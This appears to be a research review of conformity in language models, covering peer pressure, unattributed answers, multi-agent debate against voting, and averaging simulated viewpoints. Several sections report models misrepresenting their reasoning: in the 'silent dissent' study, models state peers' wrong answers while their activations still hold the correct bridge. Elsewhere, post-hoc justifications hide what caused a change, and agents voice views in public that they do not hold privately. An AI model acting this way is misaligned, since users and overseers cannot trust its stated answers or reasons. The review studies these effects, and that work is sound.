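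How the wrong answer was presented also mattered. Harmful revision reached 80.4% when it appeared as a retrieved reference and 67.7% when it appeared in a corrupted log. In a separate test, two models abandoned 97.0% of their correct answers after seeing the bare assertion, but 52.0% when the same words were described as an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu interpret these results to mean that models treat an asserted answer as evidence and weight it according to its source. This is closer to informational than to normative influence.

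If the models are treating these answers as evidence, they weigh it badly. In the same two models, six repetitions of one unattributed line overturned 74.7% of correct answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%, even though the speakers should have counted for more by the Bayesian benchmark. A single unattributed line overturned even more, 91.6%, perhaps because many identical lines look suspicious. When Hu and Qu asked the models to justify answers they had changed in the no-source condition, 95% of the justifications gave reasons drawn from the question's content, so they didn't help identify the cause.

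Even when the prompt names no speaker, a model could still infer a source for the answers. They appear with a request to answer again, so the model could take them for a hint from the user or an extract from an answer key. Presenting them as a corrupted log makes this less likely, since hints don't normally look like that, but doesn't rule it out.

The result still affects how to interpret the other experiments. Hussain and Nielbo did not test a prompt that asserted an answer without mentioning peers. They cite the fact that 84 to 89% of changed answers matched the peers' answer as evidence of social influence, but the same assertion without peers could produce this pattern. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test such a prompt either, so some of the shift toward "anxiety" may have come from repetition of the word.

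### What this implies for simulated peers

Hu and Qu's results indicate that an answer in the context can shift a model's own answer even when it isn't attributed to a speaker. Predicting other people's views could therefore cause drift, even though no actual peer is disagreeing with the model. A model that writes "most people would say B" puts B into its context, and its later answer could move toward B even if the model gives no weight to what most people think.

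The effect could be much smaller than 66.5%, though. Hu and Qu's lines present B as the answer, while a prediction presents it only as popular. Models may discount popular answers on questions where the crowd tends to be wrong. On the dataset of popular misconceptions, attributing the wrong answer to numbered people lowered harmful revision from 72.6% to 57.7%, the largest drop in any of the seven datasets. The model also generates a prediction itself, in its own words, whereas Hu and Qu supplied their lines. Wang and Koch's results suggest that this difference could either strengthen or weaken the prediction's influence.

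A drift experiment could include a no-source condition and another in which the model writes a sentence that mentions option B without endorsing it, for example by defining a term in it. If predicting that most people would say B moved the model's own answers no further than mentioning B did, the movement would not be evidence of conformity.

Hu and Qu's percentages may not hold for frontier models. The six models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, have at most 9 billion parameters, and could not reason before answering. The larger Qwen2.5 models were more easily swayed, with the no-source rate rising from 62.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.3% at 3 billion and 91.8% at 7 billion. But in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, models with at least 27 billion parameters followed unanimous wrong peers only about 7% of the time, mainly because they were better at the tasks.

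Frontier models may also switch to a narrower range of answers. When Hu and Qu asserted a randomly chosen wrong option, their small models still abandoned 60.7% of their correct answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's models almost never switched to a word with a very different meaning, even when ten participants had chosen it. But the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Hu and Qu leave frontier models to future work because their method needs the probabilities of the answer options. Repeated sampling, which Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used, would avoid this problem.

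### Dissent that a model does not state

When a model adopts its peers' answer, its internal representations may still contradict that answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such contradictions using two-step factual questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify the country as Spain, but nobody in the conversation writes "Spain". Ni and Zou call this unstated middle step the bridge. They used only questions for which a model could answer both steps and the full question correctly.

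The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the answer to a different question, such as "Rome". The researchers checked whether the model's activations still indicated Spain as it began its second answer.

They did this with the Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations in the middle of a model into words that it is ready to produce. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score,

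scores = W · norm(J h)

where h is the activation at some layer and J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into token scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so treats the middle layers as if they already used the final layer's format.

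Ni and Zou recorded how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens, in layers they had fixed in advance, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. This difference, the readout, would be 1 if the bridge always ranked that high and the unrelated place never did. They repeated the test with the model's first answer replaced by the words "(answer submitted)". The readouts in the table come only from conversations in which the model switched to its peers' answer.

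| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge readout, visible | Bridge readout, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Qwen3.5-4B rarely switched to the suggested answer when its first answer was visible, and when it did switch, it nearly always still represented the bridge. Gemma and the larger Qwen model represented the bridge less often. Llama usually switched, with almost no trace of the bridge, but a clear trace appeared once the researchers hid its first answer. The logit lens, applied to the same layers with the first answer visible, detected very little in any of the four models (at most 0.06).

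A high readout does not show that the model believes its original answer. The bridge was readable even in models that had never answered before hearing their peers, so a model can work it out from the question alone while stating something else. A low readout does not prove persuasion either, because the readout also fell when a coordinator ordered the models to report a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. It dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three. An order gives a model no reason to change its belief, so the models may have skipped the steps that lead to the correct answer.

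To test whether models that had given in could still use the bridge, Ni and Zou added the bridge's direction to the models' activations. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They chose the strength after seeing the results, so the evidence for the larger Qwen model is weak.

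Hiding the first answer had the most striking effect on behaviour, raising the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89% with the same questions and peers. Seeing its earlier answer had evidently kept the model from changing it. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden, possibly because it saw the peers' answers in the user's turn of a chat, while the other models read a plain transcript.

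If a model gives its own answer, predicts the majority and then answers again in the same conversation, it may appear immune to conformity drift only because it can see its first answer. In the design behind the drift formula, the model predicts the majority before giving any answer of its own. The closest match in Ni and Zou's experiment is a condition in which the model first answered after seeing its peers' answers. In that condition, Qwen3.5-4B adopted the peers' answer 62% of the time.

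### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

Several researchers have looked for prompts that make models conform less. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which introduced the conformity benchmark BenchForm, proposed giving the model a stronger persona or having it reflect on its answer. Early studies of such methods mostly tested whether they helped models resist wrong peers. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on that test, even though it would also fail to learn from peers who were right.

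Hussain and Nielbo tested each method with four wrong peers on questions the model had answered correctly alone, and with four correct peers on questions it had got wrong alone. The table gives their results for MMLU. Its figures for harmful revision include the few cases in which a model declined to answer.

| Method | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 59.6% |
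| One peer gives a different wrong answer | 23.6% | 55.9% |
| "Focus only on the question itself" | 20.0% | 53.8% |
| "You are a confident, independent expert" | 20.6% | 50.1% |
| Change only for a specific reason | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 17.2% | 44.3% |
| Work through the question step by step | 22.5% | 61.8% |

Every method except the last reduced beneficial revision along with harmful revision. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted the results from runs without step-by-step reasoning, the points lay close to a straight line on each of the three datasets. They had hoped that telling the model to change its answer only for a specific reason would avoid this trade-off, but that instruction did no better than the others. They attribute this to the model having only its first answer and the peers' answer to go on when it answers immediately. An instruction can make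 it favor one of the two, but gives it no information about which is right.

The reflection prompt preserves about 7.9 of every 100 correct answers that face wrong peers, but it prevents 15.3 of every 100 corrections that right peers would have produced. It therefore raises accuracy only if the model meets unanimous wrong peers on questions it got right almost twice as often as it meets unanimous right peers on questions it got wrong. In a group of fairly accurate models, the second situation may be more common.

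Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found the same trade-off in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Reflection lowered harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4%, mainly because the models returned to their first answers. Step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision to 36.5%, but also made the models less likely to accept a correction.

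Their main claim, that models are easier to mislead than to correct, is less well supported. Six wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six correct peers raised beneficial revision by only 19, from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the baseline for both was a mixed group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was already the most common in that group, so correct peers had less to add. Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions but compared peer answers with a plain request to double-check. Against that baseline, answers attributed to numbered people raised harmful revision by 47 points and beneficial revision by 48, so the asymmetry disappears.

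In Hussain and Nielbo's results, only step-by-step reasoning seemed to avoid the trade-off between resisting wrong peers and correcting wrong answers, and only on some questions. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised the share of correct answers that models kept when peers were wrong from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 62.9% to 72.5%. It changed neither figure much in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it increased resistance but reduced corrections, as the other methods did. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but someone who knew only their written rule sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

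Even in mathematics, the peers' answers may have caused few of the extra corrections. The models had given their first answers without reasoning, so some would have found the right answer on a second attempt just by working through the problem. Hussain and Nielbo did not test step-by-step reasoning without peers, which would show how many corrections the models could have made alone.

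## Debate among several models

In multi-agent debate, a model's peers answer the same question themselves instead of following a script. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Several agents, often copies of one model, each answer a question without seeing the others' answers. In the next round, every agent reads all the answers, including its own, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the group's answer is whichever one most agents give.

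Copies of one model differ only through the randomness of sampling, so debate among them falls somewhere between hearing real peers and imagining them. Their answers still indicate how often the model gives each answer, which a single answer doesn't. An agent that answered A and then sees four copies answer B has some reason to think A was an unusual answer for the model.

Suppose that agent now switches to B. It may have been unstable and would have changed its answer if simply asked again. It may have followed its peers' stated position, or their reasons may have persuaded it. The final vote is unanimous in all three cases.

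### Three sources of a changed answer

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these sources using five copies of GPT-4o. The copies answered 4,900 exam questions independently. The researchers followed all five copies on 1,040 of the questions where the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases. They continued each case in three separate conversations, all starting from the copy's first answer. In the first, they asked the copy to reconsider with no peers present. In the second, they also showed it the four peers' answers, and in the third they added the peers' reasoning. The first conversation shows what the copy would have done without peers.

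| What the agent did | Share of cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers present | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing the answers | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 2.8% | – | – | – |
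| Never changed | 32.4% | – | – | – |

Instability was the largest source, though the method favours it by counting an agent that changed its answer when alone as unstable, even if its peers would also have changed its mind. The prompt's wording matters too. In a separate test on GPQA's science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8% when asked to answer again.

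The shares also depend on the model. On exam questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers with no peers present, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus saw peers' answers, it changed only 47.8%. Someone who compared its answers only before and after a debate would have attributed the changes to the peers, even though it changed more answers without them.

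Hao and colleagues call the second row strict conformity. But they didn't test what happens when agents see the other answers without being told who gave them, so some of these changes may be the effect that Hu and Qu found with unattributed answers. The category also includes agents that sensibly treated their peers' answers as evidence.

Being persuaded by reasons was no safer than following a bare answer, since the third row has slightly more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A further test used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. In each case, one peer gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78.2% when the peer added text that said nothing about the question, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. In the same three conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 20.0%, 11.8%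 and 37.2% of the time, so the irrelevant text made the peer less convincing to that model.

A model's own explanation is a poor guide to which source influenced its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer in a debate, 65.4% had already settled on the new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed while reconsidering alone. Two other small models showed the same pattern less strongly. The reasoning in the peers' messages had more influence than the bare answers, so these models did respond to arguments, but they had often chosen an answer before they wrote their own reasoning.

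### When simulated people debate

An early study of debate between simulated people had no such control. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, assigned different nationalities to copies of GPT-3.5 and had them discuss survey questions about international relations in groups of five. Each copy answered privately before and after the discussion.

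When one agent disagreed with the other four, it changed its private answer 53.5% of the time. Dissenters who returned to their original opinion in private had, on average, expressed a different one in 43% of their statements to the group. This resembles the public compliance that psychologists observe in people. But when all five agents had started with the same opinion, 29.0% of them still gave a different one afterwards. Pressure from an opposing majority can't explain those changes, so instability probably caused some of the dissenters' changes too.

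The personas were also unstable. In 3.12% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality other than its own, usually just after someone had mentioned that nationality. After the debates, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agent's earlier answer nor anything said in the discussion. Both problems were rarer when the prompt asked the agents to collaborate (0.26% and 8.85%), even though it was the debate prompt that told them to stand firm.

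Baltaji and colleagues found that the agent opening a discussion sometimes departed from its private answer, even though it had read only who else was taking part and not their opinions. It did so more often in groups whose private opinions were more diverse. They attribute this to perceived peer pressure, which would mean that the model inferred what people of those nationalities would think and adjusted its persona's opinion in response. Another explanation is that the questions that divide the personas may also be those on which each persona's answer is least stable. Asking the opener again without the list of participants would help to separate the two explanations. In either case, the opinion was the persona's and not one the model stated as its own.

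*The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between agents based on a small Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to agree. After three rounds, the agents' final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, although their personas kept stable profiles. The score measures how similar the texts are in meaning, so two agents discussing the same topic might score fairly high without agreeing.

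Qian took questions from the same collection of surveys as Baltaji's group but used newer models without personas, and found that the models rarely changed their answers. Committees of two or three models debated 50 questions, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, the models strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71 to 96% of friendly replies and 10 to 19% of hostile ones. Their final choices still matched their initial ones 92.2 to 96.6% of the time.

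Qian also secretly told some members to oppose whatever they were replying to. The members they answered then expressed disagreement in 76.0% of replies, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates. But they changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Disagreement in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone has changed position.

These committees had less reason to change than the GPT-4o agents did. Their members strongly agreed with most of what they read, even without a tone instruction, while Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the GPT-4o agents had disagreed.

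The probabilities that Qian measured are responses to context, not lasting beliefs, and they changed once a model had stated its first answer. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it would choose a probability of 45.9% before stating an answer and 93.0% once that answer was in the context. In Inkling, another open model, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these increases to having stated an answer, not to the debate.

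### Groups that agree too much

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of models with 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, in a text chat. Each card in the puzzle has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the group decides which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right choice for this rule is the cards showing a vowel or an odd number, but most people get it wrong.

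Each agent represented one participant and started with the answer that person gave before the discussion. All agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its chat mode or its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The table shows how often every member of a group ended with the same answer.

| Groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
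|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, peers' messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Reasoning mode, peers' messages hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

The human figures understate how much people agree. About a fifth of participants never posted a message, but their last selection was still recorded, so one silent member could keep a group from counting as unanimous. In the 45 groups where everyone posted, people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time, which is still 34 points below the chat-mode groups (85.2%) and 44 points below the reasoning-mode groups (95.6%).

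Chat-mode agents depended on one another to reach agreement. Full agreement rose from 31.0% with messages hidden to 87.0% in a matched run with messages visible, and much of the increase was agreement on wrong answers. Reasoning-mode agents mostly solved the puzzle separately, and 91.0% of their groups agreed on the right answer without any exchange. Only 17.1% of these agents held throughout to the answer they were supposed to represent, compared with 34.6% in chat mode, and 85.6% of their changes moved toward the correct cards. Their results were slightly worse when they could read one another's messages, with 11.7% of groups agreeing on a wrong answer.

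The reasoning mode's success may have depended on the model's familiarity with the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the groups still agreed almost every time, but usually on a wrong answer. Shao did not hide the messages in this version, so the agents could have either misled one another or made the same mistake separately.

Excess agreement may also depend on the kind of question. A small study compared agents with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a topic with no right answer. The agents held to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students did.

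### When following the majority helps

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents built from open models worked on variants of the same puzzle. The researchers counted a switch to the majority's answer as helpful if that answer scored better than the agent's previous one, and as harmful if it scored worse. Groups with even one helpful switch tended to improve, and groups with even one harmful switch tended to get worse. The agents followed the majority more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had originally chosen.

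On a scale from 0 to 1, groups of three in which nobody started with the right answer improved their scores by 0.10 to 0.18 on average. In groups with one correct member, the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.12, but in about half of these groups it ended below that member's starting score. Groups with two correct members lost 0.02. Groups in which all three were right lost 0.105, although there was no wrong majority to follow at the start. Even random changes would lower the average in these groups, because perfect scores can only fall.

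Hao and colleagues measured the effect of correct peers more directly. They took agents that had answered wrongly and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, then varied how many of their four peers gave the right answer. The agents then answered correctly 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the ordinary groups, 49.2% of such agents had no correct peer and only 11.3% had a correct majority, so few were in the conditions where following others helps most.

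Models differ in how many peers must disagree before they change their answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told models what percentage of their peers disagreed with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so when only a minority disagreed. Both are older models.

A correct minority can also fail because its members stay silent. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out how much silence a group can afford. Suppose nearly every agent is wrong, and consider one that is right. With probability c, it hides its view and repeats the majority's answer. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. The group therefore loses correct beliefs at the rate ca. With probability 1 − c, the agent speaks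 up and prompts others to reconsider, which corrects beliefs at a net rate γ. The correct minority grows only if

(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55, so the minority can recover only if correct agents stay silent less than about 55% of the time. If agents never came to believe what they had said insincerely (a = 0), the minority could survive as long as correct agents sometimes spoke up.

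To estimate these rates in nine models, the researchers asked each agent for a private answer as well as a public one. They mainly used tasks in which the group had to pool clues held by different agents. The further a group's rate of silence rose above its threshold, the less discussion helped. Forcing agents from four of the models to always conform nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them never to conform helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave much the same answers publicly and privately.

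Reasoning models hid their views less often, but when they repeated the majority's answer in public, they were more likely to give it in private too. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. In contrast, Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved conformity to scripted peers. The results may differ because Soffer's models could often work out the answer from the question alone, whereas the agents in the discussions needed clues that only their peers had. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

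### Debate compared with a simple vote

Groups can also improve on a single answer without any discussion. Suppose each copy of a model gets a certain yes-or-no question right 60% of the time. A majority vote among five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the five copies debate instead, and each adopts the answer of a randomly chosen peer until they all agree, they are right only 60% of the time. If each adopts the initial majority's answer, they are right 68% of the time, the same as the vote. To do better than the vote, debate has to move agents toward the right answer more often than away from it.

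Theorists disagree about whether debate should make models more accurate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two accounts from 2025. In *Debate or Vote*, Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li treat debate as a martingale, a process whose expected change is zero, so an agent is on average no more likely to be right after debating than before. The other account treats debate as Bayesian inference about a hidden concept behind the question, and includes a proof that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions.

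A fair test of debate against majority voting gives both methods the same number of answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran 23 open models on 100 questions from each of four tasks. They compared a three-round debate among three agents to a majority vote over nine independent answers. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
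|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the tasks, but voting did as well as debate or better, using less than a third of the tokens. Only the difference on common-sense questions was statistically significant. In mixed teams of different models, nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts had been overflowing the models' context windows unnoticed. Before they corrected this, debate appeared 1.8 points worse than voting.

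In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a vote over the first answers was right on 76.22% of all questions. Accuracy rose to 77.35% whether agents reconsidered alone or read their peers' full reasoning, but reading the peers' reasoning used 57% more tokens. On the disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.9% of the time with the peers' reasoning and 42.2% without it. But in the group vote, the peers' reasoning corrected 107 answers and made another 107 wrong. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) similarly reports that debate beat voting only slightly because many wins and losses cancelled out.

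Debate also makes unanimous agreement less informative. Batra and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy over an initial vote by about one percentage point in two models, while the gain in a third was smaller and inconclusive. But debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. Over longer debates, three agents' answers came to provide little more information than one independent opinion.

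Debate sometimes does better than a majority vote. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer unstated attributes of products from text and images. With ten model calls for each method, debate was right 87.91% of the time and a majority vote 86.69%.

Debate seems more likely to help when agents have different information. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compared three ways of organising a group of agents against a vote that used the same amount of computation. On six benchmarks where every agent had all the information, none of the three beat the vote. Groups did beat it on a task whose answer was spread across more documents than any one agent could read, so agents could learn from their peers what they had not read themselves.

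## Whether several simulated viewpoints improve accuracy

When one model simulates several viewpoints, they all come from the same weights and so draw on the same training data. Averaging their answers could still improve accuracy if they lead to different errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### When averaging helps

Suppose that n estimates of a quantity are right on average, that each has an error variance (average squared error) of s², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error variance of their average is then

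variance = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With five estimates and r = 0.2, the variance of the average is s² × 1.8 / 5, or 36% of the variance of a single estimate. With r = 0.9, it is s² × 4.6 / 5, or 92%. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by 40% when r = 0.2 and by 4% when r = 0.9.

| Estimates in the average | Variance left when r = 0.2 | Variance left when r = 0.9 |
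|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 92% |
| 30 | 23% | 90% |

The remaining share never falls below r, however many estimates are averaged. Two estimates with r = 0.2 are therefore better than any number of estimates with r = 0.9. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the estimates share. If each estimate is 10 too high on average, their mean will also be 10 too high on average.

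A simulated viewpoint may also be less accurate than the model's own estimate, especially since models' predictions of other people can be distorted. If the typical errors of the model's own estimate and the simulated viewpoint are s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, their average has a variance of (s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁s₂) / 4. Averaging therefore improves on the model's own estimate only if s₂ is less than about 1.54 times s₁ when r = 0.2, or less than about 1.05 times s₁ when r = 0.9. The more similar the errors are, the more accurate the simulated viewpoint has to be to improve the average.

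Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than mere spread among the estimates. He collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, and used 160 of the questions to fit a simple regression that weighted the models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model or any of the standard averages. But the 15 models came from at least seven developers, and one model playing several people may make much more similar errors.

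### A person's second estimate

People can improve on their own first guess by averaging it with a second one. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, describes the original experiment, in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess for each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The gain was larger when people made the second guess three weeks later, by which time it depended less on the first.

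Imagining another person's view is a quicker way to get a different guess. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, asked nearly 2,900 people to estimate percentages, such as China's share of the world's tea production. After a first guess, some people guessed again, while others answered as a friend whose opinions were very different from their own. First and second guesses correlated at 0.33 with the friend's perspective and at 0.74 to 0.78 without it. These are correlations between guesses, while r in the formula is a correlation between errors. The true answer lay between the two guesses 35 to 42% of the time with the friend's perspective, compared with 18 to 22% without it.

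Even so, the friend's perspective produced a clear overall advantage in only one of the three experiments. It helped mostly on hard questions, defined as those with first guesses far from the truth. In the last experiment, the researchers classified the questions in advance, and the friend's perspective gave better averages on 13 of the 15 hard questions but only 5 of the 15 easy ones. When the first guess is close, a very different second guess pulls the average away from the truth. Someone who doesn't know whether a question is hard therefore can't tell whether taking the friend's perspective will help.

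*On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom* (Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda, 2023) tested the closest human parallel to asking a model what most people think. Participants gave their own estimate and then estimated how people in general would answer. Averaging the two reduced the error for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. In the second experiment, it lowered the squared error by about 97 on average, compared with about 42 for people who had guessed twice.

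Moving a numerical answer halfway toward one's prediction of public opinion gives the average of the two. This drift can improve accuracy even though the prediction adds no new observation, because a single guess is a noisy report of what someone knows, and averaging it with a second guess can remove some of the noise.

Fujisaki and colleagues also asked for a final estimate, which more closely resembles the second answer in a test of drift. Only the people who had predicted public opinion were significantly more accurate in their final estimate than in their first. But going by the midpoints of the reported intervals, squared error fell by about 25 for this group and by about 63 for people who had simply answered again, although the latter change was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that predicting public opinion improved final answers more than simply answering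 again.

### Repeated estimates from one model

In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight numerical questions, 30 times each. GPT-5's estimates of the number of units of blood donated daily were off by 20.1% on average, while the mean of those estimates was off by 9.4%. Claude's estimates of a company's share price clustered around $145, when the true figure was $184.63. Their average error and the error of their mean were both 22.55%.

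The mean of several answers is never further from the truth than the single answers are on average, so only the size of the gain is informative. The gain is zero when all the answers lie on the same side of the truth. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, found something similar in people who estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. After practice with feedback, each person gave nearly the same answer every time, and averaging one person's answers no longer helped, although averaging across people still did.

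Pooling different models' answers can make the average less accurate if some of the models are weak. Brenne and Meske found that three models' pooled estimates of the cost of rebuilding New York's subway were off by 109.5% individually and 72.1% when averaged, while the average of Claude's answers alone was off by 40.7%.

How answers are combined can matter as much as how many there are. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten older models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. For Llama 3.1 70B, the mean of 30 answers was off by 312% of the true value because a few answers were enormous. The median was off by 49%, and a single answer generated by always choosing the most probable token was off by 655%.

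Those answers came from separate runs. Several viewpoints in one reply are less independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared one direct estimate with five weighted estimates in a single reply. For one question, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a man described as a keen birdwatcher both drove a long-haul truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and their weighted average was 1.925%, almost the same as the direct estimate.

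The main study tested several current models for biases such as anchoring and hindsight. Of 45 preregistered tests, some of which didn't compare the two formats, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. The five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points when the model had to say how probable an event was just after reading that it had happened. On the same test, the format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

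A follow-up compared five estimates with weights to five without. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points, but using the weights to calculate the average changed these errors by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself had evidently altered the estimates. In a pilot with only four answers per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error on probability problems rose from 10.9 to 19.3 points when it listed five estimates freely. It fell to 6.4 when the model gave one estimate after working through the problem in steps.

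Jhang's prompts asked for several numbers rather than several people's views, so the results don't rule out a benefit from perspective-taking. They do show that a list of estimates in one reply is a poor substitute for independent attempts.

### Averages compared with discussion

Unlike an average, a discussion can give more weight to better estimates. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) compared averaging with discussion in groups of three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The group then exchanged messages, averaging seven words, for up to ten rounds to try to agree on an answer. In most tasks, each model gave a new individual answer afterwards.

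In one task, the models used a photograph to estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar. Judging by the squared errors, a typical single estimate was off by a factor of about 3.0, the average of a group's three estimates by 2.8, and the consensus the group reached through discussion by 2.5. After the discussion, the models' own answers were about as accurate as the consensus. Models that saw the other estimates but could not discuss them also improved, but by less.

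The consensus also beat the average when the models judged whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and when they forecast matches and group winners at the 2026 football World Cup. It was more accurate on 31 of the 44 World Cup events.

When three copies of the same model discussed the jars or the papers, their answers were no more accurate than the average of their first answers. This is the most relevant result for simulated viewpoints, which also come from a single model. However, the copies had no assigned roles, and roles might have made their errors less alike.

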